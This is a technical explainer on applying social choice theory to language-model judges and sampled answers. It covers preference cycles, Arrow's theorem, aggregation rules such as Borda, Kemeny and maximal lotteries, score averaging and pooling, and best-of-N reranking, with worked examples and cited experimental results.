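A cycle doesn't always prevent a system from choosing a winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where one response (the Condorcet winner) beats each of the others with 51% to 53% of the vote, while the other three form a cycle. A system that only has to return the best response can return the Condorcet winner. The cycle matters if the system has to rank all four responses, or if the winner becomes unavailable.

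Some conditions guarantee a winner but allow cycles among the other answers. Suppose the candidates are one general answer and several specialised ones, and every sample ranks the general answer first or second. If more than half of the samples rank the same specialised answer first, that answer is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, with an odd number of samples, the general answer beats each specialised one, because a specialised answer ranks above the general one only in samples where it comes first. The remaining answers can appear in any order, so they may form a cycle. These preferences are single-peaked on a tree, with the general answer at the centre and each specialised answer on its own branch.

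Condorcet winners also become rare as options multiply, but much more slowly than cycles become common. For k rankings and n options, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly like

n^(1 − k/⌈k/2⌉),

where ⌈k/2⌉ is half of k, rounded up. With three rankings, this is 1/√n, so the chance of a winner halves when the number of options quadruples. With five rankings it shrinks like n^(−2/3). In the Luce model, this remains true even if one option has a much larger weight than the rest, as long as the weights stay within fixed limits. The favourite has to beat every rival, and a growing list gives it more chances to lose.

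Even when there is no Condorcet winner, the majority relation contains some order. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the options divide in exactly one way into ranked tiers. Each tier is either a single option or a group linked by a cycle, and every option in a higher tier beats every option in a lower one. Pairwise majorities therefore narrow the choice to the top tier, but a system needs another rule to choose within it.

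## Rules that force a ranking out of cyclic comparisons

Social choice theorists have devised many rules that always return a result, even when pairwise majorities form a cycle. These rules often give different results when there is a cycle, and some contradict the pairwise majorities even when there is no cycle.

Suppose a model ranks three options 25 times. Nine samples rank them ABC, eight BCA, six CAB and two BAC, which gives these pairwise counts.

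| Pair | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 to 10 | A by 5 |
| B or C | 19 to 6 | B by 13 |
| C or A | 14 to 11 | C by 3 |

### Five rules, one table

Copeland's rule counts the pairs that each option wins and ignores the margins. Each option here wins one pair, so all three tie.

The Borda rule adds up the votes each option receives across all its pairwise comparisons. B has 10 + 19 = 29, A has 15 + 11 = 26 and C has 6 + 14 = 20, so the ranking is BAC. With full rankings of three options, this is the same as giving two points for each first place and one for each second place.

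Kemeny's rule returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. The ranking ABC contradicts the 10 votes for B over A, the 6 for C over B and the 14 for C over A, a total of 30. The runner-up, BCA, contradicts 32. With three options in a cycle, the rule reverses the weakest majority. Longer lists are harder to rank. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and no known algorithm is fast on every large problem.

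A Bradley–Terry fit finds the utilities that make the observed votes most probable under the formula in the section on pairwise voting. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of votes, options with more wins therefore get higher utilities, and the order is the same as Borda's. No set of utilities can reproduce a cycle, so the fit has to get at least one majority wrong. The fitted utilities here are about 0.22 for B, 0.05 for A and −0.27 for C. They imply that B beats A 54% of the time and A beats C 58% of the time, although the actual vote shares were only 40% and 44%.

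A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the equilibrium of a game like rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs are the vote margins. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 13 and C beats A by 3, the probabilities are 13/21 for A, 3/21 for B and 5/21 for C. Against this lottery, A wins by 5 votes with probability 3/21 and loses by 3 with probability 5/21, so its average margin is zero. The average margins for B and C are also zero.

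| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Copeland | Three-way tie |
| Borda | BAC |
| Bradley–Terry | BAC |
| Kemeny | ABC |
| Maximal lottery | A 62%, C 24%, B 14% |

The Borda winner is thus the option that the maximal lottery is least likely to choose.

### Arrow's theorem

A better rule can't remove all of these difficulties. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet five particular conditions at once when there are at least three options and more than one voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions as follows.

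- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers A to B, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.

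Each way of combining samples gives up at least one of them.

| Procedure | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority voting | Social ordering |
| Copeland, Borda, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry | Independence |
| Maximal lotteries | Social ordering, since the result is a set of probabilities |
| Majority voting on single-peaked rankings only | Unrestricted domain |
| Following one designated sample | Non-dictatorship |

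The option in the last row is less objectionable for samples than for people, because ignoring 24 samples treats nobody unfairly. However, it gives up the accuracy and repeatability that voting can add.

Kemeny's rule violates independence because its ordering of A and C can depend on where the samples rank B. Suppose six of the nine ABC samples change to ACB. Every sample still ranks A against B and A against C as before, but B's majority over C shrinks to 13 to 12. That is now the weakest majority, so the rule reverses it and returns CAB, which moves C from last place to first.

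Removing an option also removes the votes about it, so a rule's choice can depend on which other options are available (menu dependence). With the original votes, Kemeny's rule picks A from all three options but C from A and C. Any rule that follows the majority between two options must reverse like this in a three-option cycle, because whichever option it picks from the full set loses to one of the others.

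Whichever rule it uses, a system can avoid such reversals by calculating a ranking once, storing it and answering all later questions from it. However, a system that stored ABC would recommend A over C even though 14 of 25 samples preferred C. If someone later adds a fourth option, the system has to run the rule again, and the order of the first three may change.

### Reversals without a cycle

Borda and Bradley–Terry can also overturn the majority's choice when the majorities contain no cycle. If three samples rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, a majority prefers A to each of the others, but both methods rank B first.

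| Option | First places | Second places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Borda picks B from the full set, but once C is removed, A beats B by 3 to 2. A also beats C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all pick A with or without C, because they follow the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a ranking.

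B and C are next to each other in all five samples, so C could be a slightly worse version of B. Near-duplicates split their support under plurality voting, but under Borda an inferior duplicate helps the original. B gains five points for beating C while A gains only three, so anyone who wanted B to win could help it by adding C to the list.

Fitted scores have the same weakness. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with Elo, the chess rating system, which predicts results with a formula equivalent to Bradley–Terry. Player A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When the pool contains ten copies of B, the ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time. Elo scores depend on who is in the pool even when the copies are honest entries, such as several versions of one model.

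Borda has the advantage of population-consistency, which means that if two separate batches of samples both make B the winner, so does the combined batch. This is useful for a system that collects samples gradually, but no non-random rule with this property can always choose the Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no non-random rule can combine population-consistency with resistance to near-duplicates either.

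Maximal lotteries have all three properties. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that they are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and a strong form of resistance to near-duplicates, and presents this as a possible resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. However, maximal lotteries can pick the winner at random. With the lottery above, two runs on the same votes return different options 54% of the time. The choice also still depends on the menu, since A wins with certainty if C is removed, and C wins with certainty if B is removed.

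### Cycles in model judges

Most evidence on cyclic comparisons by language models comes from judges, models that compare two answers to the same instruction. Developers use them to rank other models and to choose among candidate answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. Both judges ran at temperature zero and compared each pair in both orders, twice per order.

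When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from four groups of three models, its preferences were cyclic on 4% to 8% of instructions. The rate was highest for the group whose models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% that independent coin flips would give. On more than 96% of instructions, its verdict on at least one of the three pairs changed with the order of the answers.

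When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no strict cycles among the 20 models. But the rankings depended on the baseline, which is the model the benchmark compares all the others against. Using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

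This can happen without cycles because coherent majorities aren't enough for a baseline ranking. If A beats B, A must also do at least as well as B against every possible baseline. This condition amounts to strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues found that most models violate it, and GPT-4-Turbo's averages violated it too. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers even with GPT-4o's, but gave itself a 72% win rate against Claude 3 Opus and gave GPT-4o 68%.

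Xu and colleagues removed the dependence on a baseline by comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another. Because they compared every pair on the same instructions, the fitted scores must rank the models in the same order as their average win rates, so the improvement came from the additional comparisons and not from the Bradley–Terry formula.

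### Repairing cyclic comparisons

Longer lists are much more likely to contain a cycle. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues asked judges to compare ten answers to each problem in HumanEval (programming tasks) and MATH (competition problems). With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the HumanEval problems and 38% of the MATH problems had a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so a cycle rate below 1% per group would be enough to produce these figures, and they don't show that GPT-4o was a less consistent judge than GPT-4-Turbo.

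Hu and colleagues turn the comparisons into a ranking in three steps.

1. Add up the votes of one or more judges for each pair of answers.
2. Remove comparisons with the smallest possible total weight until no cycle is left, as Kemeny's rule does. They call this step denoising.
3. Rank each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of the remaining comparisons.

The second step is too slow to do exactly on large problems, so they use a shortcut. It places any option that loses every comparison at the end, any that wins every comparison at the start, and otherwise takes the option with the largest surplus of wins over losses. On the 25 rankings above, the shortcut starts with B and returns BCA. This discards A's five-vote majority over B, whereas Kemeny's rule discards only C's three-vote majority over A. The shortcut may therefore choose a different winner from the rule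 it approximates.

In the main test, the judges chose one of ten answers written by Qwen2-72B. The table shows the scores without and with denoising.

| Judges | HumanEval | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 61.0 → 68.9 | 74.7 → 75.3 | 53.1 → 55.0 |
| Three smaller models | 69.3 → 71.9 | 74.3 → 76.6 | 54.9 → 57.0 |

The average gains are about two points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the smaller judges' 2.6-point gain there is about four problems.

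Another option is to discard the most cyclic questions before ranking. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) compared 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and on four paraphrases of each question. This gave 50 sets of comparisons in each of eight subject categories. They counted cycles of three and four models in each set, kept the 25 least cyclic sets per category, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to random selections of 20 from those 25.

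They measured each ranking's distance from the Chatbot Arena ranking on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with Prometheus, a smaller open judge. For each judge, filtering improved the ranking in five of the eight categories. It made the ranking worse for both judges in humanities and STEM.

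Huang and colleagues also prove that, under a simple noise model, keeping only sets with no cycles halves the number of sets needed to recover the true ranking by majority vote, not counting the discarded sets. With 20 models and comparisons that are right 60% of the time, fewer than one set in 10³³ would have no cycles, so in practice a developer can only keep the less cyclic ones.

### Whether cycles are noise

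Repairing cycles makes sense if there is a true order and the cycles are mistakes about it. The proof supporting Hu and colleagues' method assumes that each judge's comparisons are random distortions of an acyclic set of true preferences, and that each true preference is preserved with probability above one half. Under a related assumption, that samples follow the Mallows model, Kemeny's ranking is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true order.

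*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption and uses repaired comparisons as rewards for training a model. In its tests, 5.0% of four-answer sets were cyclic with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so newer models still produce cycles. The paper attributes most of these cycles to random error, but that conclusion comes from its noise model. The benefits for training were modest. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, a model trained on repaired comparisons scored 52.9, compared with 52.0 for one trained on Elo scores, each with a margin of error of 1.1 points.

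Some evidence fits the noise account. Cycles were most common among models of similar quality, where mistakes are easiest to make, and repair improved accuracy on problems with checkable answers. But conflicts between criteria also matter most when overall quality is similar, because neither answer is better in every respect.

Other results suggest that some cycles are systematic. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo still had cyclic preferences on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its verdict. Neither position bias nor sampling at a high temperature can explain these cases. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced its position bias but produced more cycles. Perhaps reasoning leads the judge to apply different criteria to different pairs, but the experiment didn't test this.

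Removing cycles from a judge's training data can make the judge much more coherent without bringing it much closer to human opinion. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, trained a small judge on a larger model's comparisons, with and without those that caused cycles. Filtering the data reduced the share of answers involved in a cycle from 64.3% to 50.5%. These rates are high partly because they include contradictory ties, such as a judge rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. Agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If cycles were mainly errors, this gain should have been larger, although human disagreement limits what any judge could gain, since annotators agree with one another as little as 65.7% of the time on such tasks.

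The model with the fewest cycles can also fail to give the most repeatable rankings. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had three small models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. Llama 3 8B produced the smallest share of cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings were the most similar when the researchers repeated the whole process. In simulations with a known true order, fewer cycles went with more accurate rankings, but the researchers had no equivalent test of accuracy for the real cases.

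Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the list grew, but this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations. They varied the length of the list by taking random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever causes the cycles. The result seems to count against the noise account because, if comparisons followed Bradley–Terry with evenly spaced utilities, the share should fall rapidly as the list grows, since most triples would then contain options that are far apart.

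Developers can test for noise more directly by drawing more samples for the pairs in a cycle. In the table of 25 rankings, C beats A by 14 to 11. If the model were indifferent between them, A would get 11 votes or fewer about 35% of the time, so the cycle could easily be an accident. If C still had 56% of the vote after 2,500 samples, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The other two majorities are larger, so if their shares also stayed about the same, the model's majority preferences would very likely be cyclic.

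### What a forced ranking hides

In an earlier section's example, a language model scores three answers on three criteria and prefers whichever answer wins on more of them. Its preferences are circular every time, so 25 samples per pair give three votes of 25 to 0. The rules can't separate the answers. Each answer has one Copeland win and 25 Borda votes, and the maximal lottery gives each a one-third chance. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict 25 votes, so Kemeny's rule can't choose among them. Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same utility and predicts an even split on every pair, although the language model always makes the same choice within a pair. A tie-break such as alphabetical order then decides the result.

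If the margins were slightly unequal, the rules would return a winner without a tie, but the choice would be no better justified. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when the underlying preferences are cyclic, their method can produce only the ranking closest to those preferences. The most cyclic questions may be those on which the criteria conflict, so filtering them out would leave a leaderboard that mostly reflects questions on which the criteria agree. Training on repaired comparisons would teach a model to prefer A to C when the judge consistently preferred C to A.

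Each criterion in the example gives a coherent ranking of the answers, ABC for the first, BCA for the second and CAB for the third. A system that kept these three rankings could ask the user which criterion matters most and give a consistent answer. If it keeps only a single forced ranking, it loses the information that the best answer depends on what the user wants.

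## Averaging scores and probabilities instead of counting votes

A system can ask a model to score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 9, instead of asking which of two answers is better. The system repeats this many times, averages each answer's scores, and ranks the answers by their averages.

A ranking by average score can't contain a cycle, because the averages act as a utility function, with a single number for each answer. It also avoids menu dependence, because A's score comes from a prompt that doesn't mention the other answers. Adding or removing one therefore leaves A's average, m(A), unchanged. Both guarantees hold however erratic the scores are, provided the system calculates each average once and reuses it. They also hold for medians or any other number calculated from one answer's scores alone.

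### A cycle among equal averages

Suppose a model's scores for three answers vary from sample to sample, and each answer has three equally likely scores.

| Answer | Possible scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |

If the system draws one score for A and one for B, there are nine equally likely combinations, and A scores higher in five of them. B likewise beats C, and C beats A, in five of nine. If each pair of scores counts as a vote for the higher one, large votes form a cycle in which each option beats the next with about 56% of the votes. Averaging the scores instead gives a three-way tie.

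The difference arises because a vote ignores the size of each win. A beats B more often than it loses, but it wins by 3.2 points on average and loses by 4. Average differences also have to cancel around any loop, since

(m(A) − m(B)) + (m(B) − m(C)) + (m(C) − m(A)) = 0,

so they can't all be positive. Nothing similar constrains the probabilities of winning, which here all exceed one half by 1/18.

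Averages depend on how the grades are spaced, because they use the size of each difference. If the top grade counted as 10 points instead of 9, A would have the highest mean. If the system took the square root of every score before averaging, the ranking would be CAB, because square roots lower the average more when scores are widely spread, and C's are the closest together. Neither change affects which of two scores is higher, so the votes would still form a cycle and the medians would still give the ranking BCA. Scoring answers separately therefore guarantees a coherent ranking, but which ranking it produces can depend on the statistic and the spacing of the grades.

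### Reading scores from token probabilities

A system can find a judge's average score without drawing many samples. When the judge writes its score as a single token, the softmax formula gives a probability for every possible score. The system reads the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 9, rescales them to add up to one, and sums each score times its probability. The result is the expected score, which the average of repeated samples would approach. In an example from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a judge rated a travel post about Hawaii on a five-point scale, giving a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. Greedy decoding returns the most likely score, 3, while the expected score is 3.38.

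In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the mean or the mode of a judge's distribution agrees better with people. They used GPT-4o and three smaller judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs with known human preferences. The judges scored answers separately, scored two answers together, or named the better one, with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, although many of the cases share the same judges and answers.

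The next table shows results for separate scores on RewardBench, without written reasoning. The probability of superiority is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, minus the chance that it is lower.

| Statistic | Nine-point example | Can produce cycles | Depends on spacing of grades | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Three-way tie | No | Yes | 88.0% | 79.3% |
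| Median | BCA | No | No | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mode | No unique mode | No | No | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Probability of superiority | Cycle | Yes | No | 87.8% | 78.9% |

The mean is more accurate than the mode almost entirely because it breaks ties. GPT-4o gave both answers the same modal score in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean was higher for the answer people preferred 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half right, this accounts for nearly all of the four-point gain. When the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

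The probability of superiority was almost as accurate as the mean, and it violated transitivity in at most 0.6% of the triples of MT-Bench answers. Cycles like the one in the nine-point example are therefore rare with these judges.

Having judges write out their reasoning before scoring narrowed their score distributions. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When scores are less spread out, the mean carries less information beyond the mode. The mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40 cases in which judges gave scores.

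However, Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one piece of reasoning per judgment, so the token probabilities show which scores could follow that text. Another sample might contain different reasoning that leads to a different score with equally high probability, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that samples agree. Averaging over different lines of reasoning still requires repeated sampling.

### Averaging pairwise probabilities

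Averaging scores or probabilities for pairs of answers does not guarantee transitive preferences. Suppose a model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula under each of three prompts. It chooses the top answer over the middle one 80% of the time, the middle over the bottom 80%, and the top over the bottom 94%. If the prompts produce the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the average probability of choosing A over B is (0.80 + 0.06 + 0.80)/3, or about 0.55. By symmetry, the averages for B over C and C over A are also about 0.55, so the averaged preferences form a cycle.

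In practice, averaging probabilities removes most violations of transitivity. Judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places, and many systems then record a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues found that most violations involved ties. Their alternative adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss over both orders, and returns the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the chances of A winning, tying and losing are 60%, 10% and 30% in one order, and 35%, 20% and 45% in the other. The usual method records a tie because A wins in one order and loses in the other. The totals are 95, 30 and 75, so the new method picks A.

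The share of five-answer groups with at least one violation fell from 15.22% to 4.40% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and from 24.33% to 6.01% with GPT-4o. These figures include contradictory ties like those in *ELSPR*, which a sensible judge could produce if it couldn't tell A from B or B from C but could tell A from C. The improvement therefore shows mainly that the method produces fewer arbitrary ties, and is weaker evidence about strict cycles.

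Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar drop. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before choosing between two answers, 23.4% of triples violated transitivity if the system combined the final verdicts from both orders, and 4.0% if it averaged the probabilities first.

Scoring each answer separately would bring this rate to zero, but it can reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, without reasoning and using the mean, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it compared two answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The smaller Llama judge did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3% compared with 74.2% for its best direct comparisons.

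A system can also contradict itself if it ranks answers by score but uses direct comparison when asked about two of them. In *TrustJudge*, scores and direct comparisons by Llama 3.1 70B disagreed on 23.32% of pairs. Replacing whole-number scores with expected scores on a finer scale reduced this to 14.89%, or about one pair in seven.

### The probability of a whole answer

A developer could skip the judge and rank answers by how likely the model is to write them. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. This also gives each answer one number, so the ranking for a fixed prompt has no cycles, but it is less clear whether the number measures preference.

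Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a fifty-token answer about 0.005. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but predictable filler can then improve an answer's score by raising the average.

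A language model assigns a probability to each string of text, so the probability of a recommendation spreads across its possible phrasings, just as equivalent answers split the vote under plurality voting. Adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings would fix this, but a long answer has too many to list.

If the prompt lists the options, adding C to the list changes the text from which the model calculates the probabilities of A and B, so A and B may switch order. The ranking for each list is transitive, but rankings for different lists can conflict, a problem called menu dependence.

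### Why scores can escape Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, from the previous section, applies to rules that use only rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to voters who give each option a number. Even with scores, the impossibility remains if each voter's scale can be shifted and stretched independently without changing what the scores mean. But if one point represents the same amount for every voter, adding up the scores satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.

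When scores from different samples are combined, only the size of a point has to match across samples. If a sample doubles the gaps between its scores, its preferences count twice as much. If a sample scores every answer and gives each one two extra points, the differences between the answers' totals stay the same. When each sample scores just one answer, extra points raise only that answer's total, and the system needs more samples to average them out.

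In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding up scores. His theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, such as an even chance of A or B. Suppose that the preferences of each individual and of the group follow expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

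Harsanyi's theorem applies to samples only if their scores are utilities in his sense. A score of 5 would have to mean that the answer is exactly as good as an even chance of getting an answer scored 1 or an answer scored 9. Asking for a rating from 1 to 9 doesn't ensure this. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. Equal weights are natural for samples from one prompt, since nothing distinguishes them in advance, but a developer who combines samples from different prompts or models has to justify the weights in some other way.

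### Whether two samples use the same scale

The next example shows how much a single extreme scorer can matter.

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four samples | 6 | 5 |
| Fifth sample | 1 | 9 |
| Mean of all five | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Four of the five samples score A above B, but B has the higher mean. If the fifth sample had still favored B but scored A 4 and B 6, A would have the higher mean, 5.6 to 5.2.

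Whether B's mean score is a good reason to choose it depends on why the fifth sample's scores are so far apart. The gap may reflect a dangerous error in A that the other samples missed, in which case a vote would discard important information. Or the fifth sample may have used more of the scale. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

The median limits the influence of extreme scores, and here it favours A by 6 to 5. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed using median grades in elections. The median doesn't depend on the spacing of the grades, but a grade must still mean the same thing to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the key challenge for voting by grades, because a high grade from a tough grader may be stronger praise than the same grade from a lenient one.

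Samples from one model are more likely to share a common scale than human voters are, because they come from the same weights and instructions. Any differences in harshness between samples are random and average out over many samples. But differences in how much of the scale samples use won't average out if they correlate with preferences. If the 20% of samples that prefer B always give more extreme scores, as in the table, B will keep the higher mean however many samples the system draws.

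A judge may also favor some numbers over others. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and scored on a 99-point scale, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 on MT-Bench, but each adjacent number only 0.002. The choice of scale can matter even with a single judge. Changing from a 9-point to a 99-point scale changed the verdict based on mean scores for roughly 4% to 15% of RewardBench pairs, depending on the judge and whether it reasoned first.

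### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Systems that combine several prompts or judges can pool their full score distributions before calculating an expected score. Let P_j(k) be the probability that judge j gives score k, and let the weights w_j add up to one. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities:

P(k) = Σ w_j · P_j(k).

Logarithmic pooling averages their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying weighted powers of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one:

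P(k) ∝ Π P_j(k)^(w_j).

The two methods treat disagreement differently, as this example with equal weights shows.

| Score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 39% | 29% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 20.4% |

Linear pooling keeps each judge's most probable score likely. Logarithmic pooling favours the score to which neither judge gives a low probability. It also lets one judge nearly rule out a score by giving it a tiny probability. If judge 2's probability for a score of 3 fell from 1% to one in a million, the logarithmic pool's probability for that score would fall from 20% to about 0.3%, while the linear pool's would fall only from 40.5% to 40%.

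With linear pooling, the pooled expected score is the weighted average of the judges' expected scores. The result is also the same whether the system merges grades, such as 8 and 9 into "excellent", before or after pooling.

In logarithmic pooling, the pooled odds between two scores depend only on each judge's odds between those two, so removing a third score and rescaling doesn't change them. Updating on shared evidence also gives the same result before or after pooling, because the update multiplies every judge's probabilities by the same factors.

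Logarithmic pooling is useful for pairwise choices because it preserves odds. If each prompt's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of A over B equal A's utility minus B's, so averaging the log-odds is the same as averaging the utilities and produces a ranking. In the earlier example with three prompts, linear pooling produces a cycle, while logarithmic pooling produces a three-way tie. This method works only if each prompt's own choices follow the formula.

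When the judges score answers separately, linear and logarithmic pooling each give every answer one expected score, so neither can produce a cycle. But logarithmic pooling can reverse a ranking that all the judges share. Suppose two judges both put all their probability for B on a score of 2. For A, one judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, and the other between 1 and 4. A's expected scores are 3 and 2.5, so both judges rank it above B. But 1 is the only score for A to which both judges give any probability, so the pool gives A a score of 1 and ranks B first. The reversal would remain if each judge spread 2% of its probability over the other scores. Linear pooling can't cause this reversal, because it averages the judges' expected scores, and A's average must be higher if every judge gives A a higher expected score.

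### Pooling judges in practice

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) applies logarithmic pooling to six small judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. For each answer, a small neural network trained on human scores uses the judges' score distributions to assign each judge a weight. The system then pools the distributions with these weights and takes the expected score.

The main test covered ten combinations of dataset and score range. The learned weights raised the average rank correlation with human scores to 0.383, from 0.304 for a logarithmic pool with equal weights. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, and the learned weights' lead over it could have been due to chance. Over an expanded set of 16 combinations, they beat the best single judge by 0.039, which was statistically significant. In a separate comparison with the same network design, logarithmic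 pooling reached 0.407 and linear pooling 0.383.

Adding judges sometimes made the results much worse. On translations scored from 1 to 5, the best single judge had a correlation of 0.141, while the equal-weight logarithmic pool of all six judges had a correlation of 0.002. Keeping only two judges and retraining the network raised the correlation to 0.165. Liu, James and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a weak judge, which can strongly affect a logarithmic pool by giving good scores very low probabilities.

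The choice of score range also mattered. Each of the five ranges tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best in at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Because the network chooses new weights for each answer, the system may score A mostly with a strict judge and B mostly with a lenient one. The ranking is still transitive, since each answer gets one number, but B may rank first only because its judge was more lenient. Training on human scores discourages such errors but doesn't rule them out. In a linear pool, fixed weights avoid this problem because each judge's influence on the expected score is the same for every answer.

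## Best-of-N reranking and the coherence of the scorer

The scores in the previous section ranked a fixed list of answers. In best-of-N, a language model writes the answers, so the list changes from run to run. The method has three steps.

1. Draw N candidate answers to one prompt, independently of one another.
2. Have a scorer give each candidate a number. The scorer is often a reward model, a language model retrained to output a number instead of text.
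3. Return the candidate with the highest number.

### How selection shifts the output

Suppose scores are continuous, so two candidates never tie. Let F(t) be the chance that one candidate scores t or less. The best of N candidates scores t or less only if all N do, which has probability F(t)^N. Differentiating this gives the probability that best-of-N returns an answer y with score s(y):

π_N(y) = π(y) · N · F(s(y))^(N−1),

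where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y in a single sample. With N = 16, selection makes the highest-scoring answers 16 times as likely. Answers at about the 83rd percentile are as likely as before, and an answer with the median score is about 2,000 times less likely.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the overall shift. It is the average of log(π_N(y)/π(y)) over the answers that best-of-N returns. For those answers, the logarithm of F(s(y)) averages −1/N, so the divergence is

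log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, so a typical returned answer is about six times as likely as it would be in a single sample. For N = 1,024 the value rises only to 5.9.

If candidates can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. When a random number attached to each candidate breaks ties, the formula is exact for the answer and its number together, and ignoring the number can only reduce the divergence. If the model always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

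### One ranking for every candidate set

Suppose the scorer gives each possible answer y to a given prompt a fixed score s(y), and a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, breaks ties. These scores act as a utility function, like the average scores in the previous section, so the system's choices from every candidate set fit one ranking.

This result holds for any probabilities π(y). Whether the system chooses coherently among its candidates depends only on the scorer, even if the model that writes the candidates is erratic and its own pairwise preferences are cyclic.

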